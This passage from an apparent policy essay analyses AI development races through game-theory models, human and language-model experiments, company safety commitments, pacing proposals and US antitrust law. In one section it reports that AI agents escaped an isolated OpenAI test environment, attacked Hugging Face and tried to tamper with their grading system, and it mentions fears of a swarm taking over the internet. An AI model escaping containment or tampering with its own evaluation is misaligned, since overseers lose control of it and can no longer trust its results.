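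Fudenberg and Koh infer that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, perhaps through an outside evaluator working inside the company. Their calculation rests on the generous assumption that a capability creates no danger until the firm deploys it. If a system could escape or do damage during internal testing, secret racing would be riskier for the cheating firm, but it would also expose the honest rival to a danger the rival could not see.

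Learning sooner that a rival has stopped is not always better, however. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study firms that can stop developing only once, permanently. Each firm learns that the other has stopped after a random delay. If the news is slow enough, racing until disaster is an equilibrium even when both firms would stop if each could see at once that the other had stopped. This is because a firm that stopped would fall behind for a long time before its rival stopped too.

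They then suppose that each firm fears its rival may be a type that never stops. In one of their numerical examples the danger is so great that even a one-in-twelve chance of facing a rational rival can be enough to justify stopping. Starting from that level of trust, the effect of faster news reverses twice:

- If news takes three periods on average, two rational firms can agree to stop on the same date.
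- If it takes one period, that agreement fails and every equilibrium is a race to disaster. Each firm would rather keep going for a short while and check that its rival has really stopped.
- If it takes half a period, a rational firm does better to stop first than to race for ever, because a rational rival will follow so quickly.

A modest improvement in monitoring could thus undermine a fragile agreement that a larger improvement would support. This result applies to permanent stops between firms with moderate trust in each other. In the pacing model, where firms can speed up again, a shorter lag never makes restraint harder.

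### States that pause out of self-interest

Roussel and colleagues ask whether two states would accept a moratorium on artificial superintelligence. In their model, each state either pauses or races. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a state that races and wins has a 15 per cent risk of losing control of the superintelligence. A state that pauses and still wins has no such risk. A safe victory is worth 1, and defeat is worth 0 if the winner takes everything. If either state loses control, both states lose *C*.

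The outcome depends on how large *C* must be before each state will pause. A state prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival when

*C* ≥ (*W*/(1 − *s*)) × (1 − exp(−(1 − *s*)/σ)) × *q* − 1.

Here *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, *s* is the chance that a racing winner keeps control (0.85), and σ measures uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. The last term, *q*, is the state's chance of losing when both make the same choice. A similar formula gives the higher value of *C* at which a state would pause even if its rival raced. With *W* at 1 and σ at 0.1, the formulas yield these thresholds:

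| Leader's chance of winning if both choose alike | Leader joins a mutual pause | Laggard joins a mutual pause | Leader pauses even if the laggard races | Laggard pauses even if the leader races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.59 | 1.59 | 8.86 | 8.86 |
| 73% | 0.39 | 2.79 | 4.31 | 13.42 |
| 88% | any cost | 3.56 | 1.35 | 16.38 |

Suppose both states put the cost of catastrophe at 2, meaning that it is twice as far below defeat as defeat is below victory. If they are equally likely to win, they are in a stag hunt and will pause if they trust each other. If the leader has a 73 per cent chance of winning, the laggard races whatever the leader does, so the leader races too. If the leader has an 88 per cent chance, it pauses even though the laggard is racing, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". In both unequal cases the laggard refuses to pause, although it fears disaster as much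 as the leader does.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, is less discouraging about laggards. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard does not use a risky technology unless it first catches up with the leader. Lower hostility also helps in the moratorium model, where reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 lowers the threshold for a mutual pause between equals from 1.59 to 0.81. More uncertainty about how to build superintelligence lowers the threshold too, because cutting corners then does less to help a developer win.

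The "moratorium" in this model is weaker than the word usually implies, because both states keep racing but develop AI carefully. One of them still wins, and the leader is still more likely to, which explains why a strong leader finds the moratorium so attractive. A ban that froze both states where they stood, or let the laggard catch up, would take away the victory the leader expects. The leader might then be much harder to persuade than the table suggests.

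Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion in *The Manhattan Trap*. They assume that states care most about survival. Such states should want nobody to build superintelligence, because of the dangers of war, losing control of the AI and a seizure of power at home, as long as each expects the other to hold back.

Katzke and Futerman leave it unclear how confident a state must be in its rival's restraint before it holds back too. Their payoff table requires only a one-in-nine chance that the rival will hold back, but one of their examples requires far more. In that example, the United States believes that building a superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control, and that if it abstains there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which it considers as disastrous as losing control. It therefore builds, although it is 80 per cent confident that China will hold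 back. It would abstain only if that confidence exceeded 90 per cent.

The numbers differ because the table treats being left behind as barely worse than a mutual race, while the example treats it as equal to extinction. Katzke and Futerman can reply that the 10 per cent covers only loss of control. If the risks of war and of a seizure of power at home brought the total danger of building above 20 per cent, the United States would abstain at the same level of confidence in China. Their case for cooperation therefore holds only if the race is very dangerous or the United States has good reason to believe that its rival is not racing.

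### When rivals believe different things

The pacing model, the moratorium model and *The Manhattan Trap* all depend on both sides seeing a large, shared danger. Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms know the hazard. Roussel and colleagues treat the harm from a catastrophe as an objective fact and leave differing beliefs to later work.

In the pacing example, as in the two-developer game, one side that sees little danger is enough to cause a race. If firm A puts the hazard at 0.05 and firm B puts it at 0.15, both will race. Even if B feared a hazard of 0.3 and slowed down, A would overtake it, and the danger would then depend only on A's speed. To slow A down, B would have to change A's payoffs or persuade A that the hazard is higher.

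Rivals can also agree that AI is dangerous while each trusts its own system more than the other's. In the moratorium model, a state that is level with its rival and thinks its own racing carries a 15 per cent risk will join a mutual pause once *C* reaches 1.59. If it thinks its engineers have cut the risk to 2 per cent, the threshold rises to 3.53, even though it also gains less speed from racing in the model. A state's confidence in its own safety work can therefore make it less willing to pause, even when each side fears the other's AI.

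The heads of the leading companies seem closer to a shared belief than governments do. Fudenberg and Koh recount that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Hassabis said he thought he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

Roussel and colleagues argue that states are moving the same way, citing warnings from experts, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that governments founded from 2023. This evidence shows rising concern, but it doesn't show that leaders fear losing control of AI more than losing to a rival. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote President Trump's view that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They also judge that China does not yet appear determined to race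 to superintelligence. If that is right, American leaders who race because they think China is racing may provoke China into doing so.

Rivals' beliefs about each other's capabilities also matter. Rendall and colleagues expect states to disagree about how AI affects the balance of power, because states cannot count AI systems the way they count missiles, and tests of AI systems' abilities are imprecise. A state that overestimates its rival may take unnecessary risks. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that Albert Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

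Emery-Xu and colleagues examine such errors by changing the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman so that the better performer usually, but not always, wins. They call a race decisive if a small lead in performance makes winning much more likely. The same lead might give a 60 per cent chance of victory in a less decisive race and a 98 per cent chance in a more decisive one. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety can then greatly raise the chance of winning.

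When rival states learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if they are far apart but cut safety drastically if they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge except in highly decisive races, where the safety cuts between close rivals outweigh the reduced competition between distant ones. AI could be such a race if a small lead in automating AI research quickly grows into a large one. Their model covers knowledge of capabilities but not disagreement between states about the danger itself.

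This finding is consistent with the case for transparency in the repeated dilemma, where a developer needs to see what its rival is doing so that it can respond to a breach. In a single race, the risk comes from seeing how far a rival has got. An inspector could avoid this risk and still expose breaches by reporting whether a company was keeping to an agreed speed, without disclosing how good its models were. Pacing along a common safety threshold requires more information, because the firms must also know that neither has crossed it.

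History offers little direct evidence of restraint on the scale these models describe. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) finds no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The models show that such restraint could be rational if the danger were great enough, but past rivals may never have faced a weapon whose development seemed so likely to destroy whoever developed it.

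## What penalties and rewards do to a race: models and experiments

A government can make racing unprofitable for a company whatever its rivals do, but it has to find out who is racing. In the two-developer game, a developer whose rival is careful gains 4 more by racing than by being careful. If the government detects racing with probability *q* and then imposes a penalty *F*, the expected penalty, *qF*, must exceed 4 to deter racing. With a one-in-four chance of detection, *F* must exceed 16.

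| Chance of detection | Penalty must exceed, if the rival is careful | Penalty must exceed, if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 2 |
| 50% | 8 | 4 |
| 25% | 16 | 8 |
| 10% | 40 | 20 |
| 5% | 80 | 40 |

If the developer races until the government catches it, while its rival stays careful, and the chance of being caught is one in four each round, it races for four rounds on average. It gains an extra 4 in each round, so the penalty has to be 16 to cancel the average gain.

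If the chance of detection is below about 29 per cent, the penalty must exceed 14, the developer's entire payoff from a round of racing. A company may be unable to pay that much, which is also a problem with damages. A government may be unwilling to ruin a company it is counting on to stay ahead of China.

Developers will take this reluctance into account. Suppose they expect the government to collect a penalty of 12 whenever it detects racing, but to collect a penalty of 24 only half the time. If the chance of detection, *q*, is 0.25, the expected penalty is 3 in both cases, so the larger penalty deters racing no more than the smaller one. The game becomes chicken, and one developer still races. Doubling the chance of detection while keeping the penalty at 12 raises the expected penalty to 6, which is enough to make both developers careful.

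### When punishment helps, and when it slows useful work

The Anh Han, a researcher at Teesside University, and several co-authors have modelled large populations of developers that learn by imitation. In their basic model, from *To regulate or not* (2019), pairs of teams race for a prize. Safe teams pay for precautions and advance one step per round, while unsafe teams pay nothing and advance faster, for example by 1.5 steps. If an unsafe team wins, a disaster may wipe out its gains. Teams occasionally compare their earnings with another team's, and they are more likely to copy that team the more it earns.

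When the prize is large and close, the income teams earn along the way hardly matters. The table shows each team's earnings per round, where 1 is half the prize divided by the number of rounds in a safe race, and *d* is the chance of disaster.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe team | 1 | 0 |
| Unsafe team | 3(1 − *d*) | 1.5(1 − *d*) |

An unsafe team that meets a safe one takes the whole prize instead of half, in two-thirds of the time, so it earns at three times the rate before *d* is taken into account. Teams do better if all are safe than if all are unsafe once *d* exceeds 33 per cent. But in a population split evenly between the two types, safe teams earn 0.5 on average and unsafe teams earn 2.25(1 − *d*), so safety spreads only once *d* exceeds 78 per cent. Between 33 and 78 per cent, teams in such a population copy one another until all are unsafe, which leaves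 them worse off than if all were safe. The game in this range is a prisoner's dilemma up to 67 per cent and a stag hunt above that.

Copying a rival's last move, which can sustain cooperation in a repeated dilemma, does not help here. A team that starts safe and then copies an unsafe rival is half a step behind after one round and never catches up. Weak penalties don't help much either. In the usual version of the model, an unsafe team that can lose only the current round's income risks at most 2.4 a round, while the prize is worth 100 for every round of a safe race. A fine based on current sales could fail for the same reason if developers are racing for a much larger prize.

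*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) added teams that are always safe and slow down any rival that was unsafe in the previous round, even though doing so slows them down too. They might do this by reporting the rival or refusing to share research with it. Because the teams themselves do the punishing, the model fits states as well as companies. For example, a state that refuses to sell chips to a rival also loses the sales.

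Punishment of this kind can work even if it slows the punisher as much as the offender. If it stops both, nobody wins the prize, and safety prevails when the risk is between 33 and 78 per cent. If it stops the punisher but only slows the offender to a quarter of its speed, Han and colleagues' formula implies that it works when the risk is above about 56 per cent.

When punishing harms the punisher little and the target a lot, punishers also take over in races where the risk is below 33 per cent, although the teams would earn more if all were unsafe. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. They count only the teams' own earnings, and a disaster in their model harms only the team that caused it. If disasters also hurt the public, some of the fast work that punishment prevents would do more harm than good.

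Rewards avoid this drawback. Han and colleagues also tried teams that slow themselves down to speed up safe rivals. Such teams stay rare, because a safe team that gives no rewards can still receive them, but they help safety to spread while they are present. In dangerous races, rewards work better than punishment only when the giver loses a lot of speed and the receiver gains much more, such as when the giver loses 1.5 units and the receiver gains 3.

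Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and punishment when the danger is clearly high. That advice makes sense if holding back a harmless technology is the worse mistake, but it is much less convincing if an unsafe winner could cause a catastrophe for everyone.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) models a third option, which is to punish only teams that promised to be safe and broke that promise. An overview of this research, *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), reports that such punishment greatly reduces unsafe behaviour in dangerous races without holding back useful work in other races.

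### Unequal developers

In these models every team is equally likely to meet every other. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues instead placed teams in networks where a few teams have many rivals and most have only a few. Unsafe behaviour became much less common when the prize was close, and the teams with the most rivals were the most likely to be safe. When the researchers made some of these teams permanently safe, many others became safe too, while fast work in low-risk races fell only gradually.

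In very long races, where the income from each round matters more than the prize, making the best-connected team in a thousand permanently safe was usually enough to make all the others safe too. But in some long races teams are already too careful for their own good, and there the same measure easily stifled useful work.

This suggests that a regulator could concentrate on a few central companies, but the result may not carry over to frontier AI. Teams in the model differ in how many rivals they have, and well-connected teams are influential because they add up their earnings from many races. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each team's earnings by its number of rivals, most of the benefit disappeared. Frontier AI has a handful of leading developers that all compete with one another, which is closer to the case where every team has the same number of rivals. The model also leaves out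 gaps in capability, which can make a lagging state refuse a pause, as Roussel and colleagues found.

A more general weakness is that most of this research assumes the winner takes everything. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that several advanced AI systems might coexist instead, and that the models leave out the social setting in which companies work.

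### People in a race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and Han tested a similar race on people. They recruited 471 participants online in 2024 and 2025, and 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test of the rules. Each participant played a company racing against one other. In every round, both chose at the same time between safe development, which advanced them by 1 step, and unsafe development, which advanced them by 1.5 steps and paid more.

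From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, which gives nine rounds on average. The player in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared them. Winners could then lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Losers faced no such risk and kept their small earnings from each round.

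| Maximum risk | Participants analysed | Safe choices from the second round on |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 36.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 44.2% |
| 90% | 136 | 43.6% |

Domingos and Han had predicted that people would choose safety more often at 90 per cent than at 60, but they found no such increase. People's choices in an earlier gambling task also did not predict how they would play. Domingos and Han added the 10 per cent group later. Its members chose safety less often, but 69 per cent of them were South African, compared with 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group. The difference in how often they chose safety was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

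The rules help explain why such a large maximum risk deterred players so little, much as a large fine deters little if the government rarely collects it. In a nine-round race against a rival that is always safe, a player needs only one unsafe round to win. Even when the maximum risk is 90 per cent, that round carries a risk of only 10 per cent, and it raises the player's expected earnings from 59 points to about 99.

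Participants responded more clearly to their rivals. The odds that a participant would be unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if their rival had been unsafe in the previous round. The evidence that falling behind made people less safe is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the fullest analysis, being ahead was associated with safer play when both players had just been safe, but this result was barely statistically significant. When only the player who was ahead had just been unsafe, the estimate was in the opposite direction. Domingos and Han had not planned any of these analyses in advance.

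An experiment with a maximum bonus of £5 can show how people respond when one feature of a race changes and the rest stays fixed. Strangers match each other's unsafe choices even for such small sums, which suggests that matching does not depend on national rivalry or a vast prize. The experiment can't show how often a real company would cut safety work, because companies have boards, lawyers and reputations, and they decide over months. It also can't reproduce the fear a state's leaders may have that defeat would threaten the state's survival.

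Nobody in this game could impose a penalty, and a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. The game therefore doesn't test whether a fine would deter racing, or whether people would act differently if their choices endangered others. Domingos and Han list liability, monitoring and a coordinated slowdown among the things to test next.

### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) reports how language models played this game. Over the first five rounds, people chose safety 44 per cent of the time. GPT-5-nano did so 83 per cent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 78 per cent, Claude Opus 5 67 per cent and GPT-5.4-nano 46 per cent, while three Gemini models ranged from 17 to 27 per cent. Claude Opus 5 almost always chose the unsafe option at the lowest risk and the safe option at the highest, while GPT-5-nano's choices hardly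 changed with risk.

Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three to five players, using the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose safety 84 per cent of the time with three players, 73 per cent with four and 78 per cent with five. The figures for GPT-5.4-nano were 16, 13 and 16 per cent. Neither model became steadily less safe as the number of players increased. This is a weak test of whether more competitors make a race more dangerous, because the payoffs in each round also changed with the number of players, and they ran only ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size.

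Probably not every model understood the game. When Pham and colleagues questioned one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, it recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. Changing the wording to describe a company's executive as a risk-taker instead of very cautious also raised unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. These results are therefore a poor guide to how people or companies would behave. They are more relevant when companies or governments let such models advise them or act for them.

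### Which mechanisms lead models to cooperate

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 AI models on 1,535 high-stakes stories, each built around a standard game from game theory. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or deploy them faster while a rival state makes the same choice. Each model played against itself. The models reached the outcome with the highest total payoff in 61 per cent of all stories, but in only 47 per cent of the prisoner's dilemmas. In those dilemmas, Claude 4.5 Opus chose the cooperative action 98 per cent of the time, while Grok 4.1 Fast chose it 2 per cent of the time.

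Models cooperated less when a story gave the payoffs as numbers. When Cobben and colleagues removed the story and left only the numbers, the models defected in about 91 per cent of prisoner's dilemmas. Models may therefore cooperate more often in realistic settings than they do in abstract games.

Cobben and colleagues then told six models that an institution was in place. Without one, these models reached the best outcome 62 per cent of the time. A trusted mediator that privately recommended an action to each side raised this by 31 percentage points, and binding contracts raised it by 3. Penalties for breaking an agreement, side payments and non-binding messages had effects between these two. Some of the mediator's success may come from developers training models to follow instructions, so a human government might not respond to a mediator the same way.

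In games of chicken, contracts raised the share of mutual crashes from 6 per cent to 38 per cent, and messages raised it to 26 per cent. Models often drove straight on when they had information that the other side would swerve. Similarly, an AI developer's binding public commitment to be careful could encourage a rival to race, unless the rival was also bound or faced a penalty for racing.

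## Agreements among AI companies and the antitrust problem

AI companies have promised several times since 2023 to develop their models carefully. They faced no penalty for breaking these promises, so the promises show how far concern for reputation can make a company keep its word while its rivals move faster.

### The record of voluntary promises

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, and nine more companies joined later. They agreed to have outsiders test their models before release, to share information about risks, and to protect their model weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy a model. Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani scored all 16 companies on their public disclosures in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). OpenAI scored highest,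 at 83 per cent, but the average was about half. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting weights. Some of these companies may protect their weights well without disclosing it, but rivals have little reason to trust commitments they cannot verify.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks stating what level of risk they would not accept, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the frameworks that twelve companies had published by then, using 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ran from 8 to 35 per cent. They measure the quality of the written frameworks, not whether the companies followed them.

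Some frameworks let a company relax its safeguards if a rival does. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protection. It promised to announce any such change and to stay more protective than that rival. Anthropic's policy had a similar clause. These clauses resemble the rule in the repeated prisoner's dilemma where a developer is careful until the other one races, and they spare a company from being the only careful one. But each company decides for itself whether a rival has triggered its clause, and if every company has one, a single careless release could lead them all to relax their safeguards.

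Companies can also rewrite their promises. In a 2023 policy, Anthropic sorted models into safety levels and promised to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. It released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections in May 2025. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic had not published the detailed warning-sign tests it had promised for level 4. Anthropic replied that it had revised the policy in October 2024 and that the current version included capability thresholds for level 4.

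In February 2026 Anthropic, which had built its reputation on caution, went further and removed its unilateral commitment to pause if it could not make its models safe enough. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". This is the fear motive from the two-developer game.

### From the Hugging Face incident to a call for pacing

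In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents escaped an isolated environment where OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to tamper with the system that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. OpenAI paused its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), slowed other development and stopped work on its next model, Astra. California later sued OpenAI over the incident.

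Also in July, employees of the leading AI companies signed a statement about pacing that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*).

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and the Hugging Face incident had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the dangers from the weak models of the time. But he now argued that even an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the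 risk.

His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this whatever its rivals did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei expected this to need government support.
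3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Holland & Knight give a checkpoint as an example of the second step. If a model could break into computer systems on its own at a certain success rate, its maker would have to pass specified safety tests before developing or deploying it further. Companies could also limit their training compute, the kinds of training they run, or their use of AI to improve AI.

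Sam Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis voiced agreement on the same day as the essay. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, did not voice agreement. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that he said a company unsure of its product's safety should not release it. That advice does not help a careful company whose rival releases anyway. President Trump dismissed the fear that AI would destroy humanity as a "hoax".

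Amodei's rivals had endorsed a principle, but only the first step, admitting evaluators, came with a definite commitment. That step is the least demanding because a company can take it without slowing down.

### What the White House accord commits anyone to do

On 29 September President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes much of its text. The accord describes four layers of control:

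- The company monitors its models during training and use, above all for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and ensures that they do not hack other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same thing.
- A committee of independent directors receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

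In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former negotiator for the American committee that reviews foreign investments argues that the accord's verbs matter more than its list of four layers. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the layers, which is an opinion and so can't be violated. They use "will" only when they promise to meet regularly to set standards. A slightly firmer sentence says that their companies "are committed to doing this", but the accord contains no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding", and Hobbes dismissed covenants of that kind as mere words.

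Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and no method of testing. The outside auditor must assess whether a company's controls work "as intended", so a company could pass with controls designed to do little. None of the four layers concerns speed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

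The accord may matter more as a draft for legislation than as a promise. Its signatories accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If Congress did so, the companies would find it awkward to oppose rules they had already agreed to, and the law could set penalties for breaking them.

### Why American law may forbid an agreed slowdown

If AI companies agreed on a speed of development, their agreement would be subject to Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, which prohibits every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade in some way, so the Supreme Court has long read the law as banning only unreasonable restraints. Judges have two ways of deciding whether a restraint is unreasonable.

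Courts treat some agreements as illegal *per se*, meaning that they condemn them without examining their effects. Examples include price fixing, dividing up markets, and "naked" agreements between competitors to restrict output, which have no purpose except the restriction. Courts judge other agreements under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. They usually do this when the restriction is part of a genuine joint project, such as shared research.

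Holland & Knight warn that a court could see a pacing agreement as an output restriction, because competitors would be limiting the quality or pace of what they produce. If the court considered the restriction naked, a good motive would probably not make it legal. A group of lawyers in Washington, D.C., jointly refused to take new cases defending poor clients until the city raised their fees. In 1990 the Supreme Court held this boycott illegal *per se*, although better pay might have improved the defence of the poor.

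The rule of reason may not protect agreements that limit competition for the sake of safety. An association of engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. One expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) argues that this case may prevent courts from weighing safety gains against harm to competition. AI companies would therefore do better to argue that common safety standards help competition, for example by letting buyers compare products whose safety they cannot judge themselves.

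The form of an agreement also matters. Holland & Knight contrast a joint promise to slow down with a promise to fund safety research jointly while each company sets its own timetable. A court would view the second much more favorably.

Congress has given joint research some protection from antitrust law. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint ventures, and ventures that notify the government are liable only for actual damages instead of triple damages. But the Act generally doesn't protect agreements that restrict a member's own separate research, such as a speed limit on AI development.

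| What AI companies might do | Likely position under the Sherman Act |
|---|---|
| One company slows down by its own decision | Lawful |
| Several share reports of attacks, incidents and model flaws | Usually lawful if they leave out prices and business plans |
| Several fund joint safety research but keep separate timetables | Rule of reason, with lower damages for a notified venture |
| Several agree on tests a model must pass before further development | Uncertain, because the tests could delay products |
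| Several agree to limit compute or speed | Possibly illegal *per se* |
| The government imposes one limit on all of them | No agreement between competitors to challenge |

### What the enforcers and the plaintiffs want

Amodei had asked only for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

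Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that companies would use both to keep competitors out. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, was more open, saying he thought existing law could accommodate safety work and offering to meet any leading lab with a concern. A legal analysis published by Mondaq reports that the department is considering new guidance. Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, enforcers in the Biden administration, also saw no need for an exemption. Most experts surveyed by the Chamber in November 2026 agreed, though many wanted guidance.

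Woodward suggests modeling new guidance on a 2014 policy statement in which the agencies reassured companies that they could share technical information about cyberattacks. Similar guidance would cover a warning that AI agents had found a new way out of a test environment, but it would not clearly cover a conversation about how fast to train the next model. Guidance also binds only the agency that issues it, so states and private plaintiffs could still sue.

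A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it would challenge a planned agreement. Asking costs little compared with training a model. If AI companies submitted a specific pacing agreement and the department said it would challenge it, they would have good evidence that antitrust law was stopping them. Until they ask, they can blame the law for a reluctance that may be partly commercial.

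On 18 September, before any guidance was issued, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California in *Buist v. Anthropic*. They seek an injunction and triple damages for a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' public replies as acceptance, and that their complaint contains no leaked messages. They also cite Amodei's remark about a waiver as a sign that the companies knew the legal risk. Two days after the essay, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption. OpenAI's policy chief then confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

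The plaintiffs accept that AI may be dangerous. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their argument that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

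The plaintiffs' case has two weak points. Each executive could have decided alone that slowing down was wise, so their public support for the idea is not necessarily an agreement. The plaintiffs must also show that subscribers lost something, which will be harder the less the AI companies have slowed down. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes, alongside *Buist*, a separate case in which a judge dismissed consumers' claim that Google's search deals had held back innovation, because they had no evidence that better search would otherwise have existed.

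The lawsuit may discourage cooperation even if it fails. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, peaceful messages calm rivals. The plaintiffs present messages of this kind as evidence of a conspiracy, so a cautious lawyer might advise a chief executive to stop sending them.

### Is pacing a cartel?

Critics on both the right and the left suspect that the companies want protection from competitors. *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, argues that new rules would burden small companies more than large ones and might be aimed at free, open models. Pacing would also let the leaders cut their enormous spending on training without fear of being overtaken. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse". The White House had already discussed the regulation of advanced models with the large companies in August, and *Washington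 is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller labs were unhappy with the secrecy.

Economically, a pacing agreement has much in common with a cartel, whose members are also in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The American Conservative compares embedded evaluators to the published freight rates that American railways once lobbied for, which exposed any railway that secretly cut its prices. The comparison is apt because inspection makes both kinds of agreement more stable. Both also fail if outsiders can ignore them, so the companies' wish to include everyone is weak evidence of their motives.

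Customers gain nothing when railways agree to keep prices high. When AI companies agree to slow down, customers wait longer for better models, but they and everyone else are exposed to less danger. In Gan's model, a common rule set only to serve the companies' own interests removed most of the risk of catastrophe. Such an agreement could therefore protect the public if the danger is large. If the danger is small, customers wait longer and get little in return. Companies may also coordinate on something unsafe, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms profit by taking turns at risky development.

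Amodei responds to the cartel charge by arguing that the most effective way to pace AI development is to regulate all leading American developers, including unwilling ones. This answers the legal objection, since a government would set the limit, but only partly answers the commercial one, because companies can shape regulation to suit themselves. A limit that applied only to models with dangerous capabilities, and was lifted for any model that passed the required tests, would give newcomers room to grow. An agreement that fixed each company's position relative to its competitors could fairly be called a cartel, whatever its members believed about safety.

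### Evaluators inside the companies

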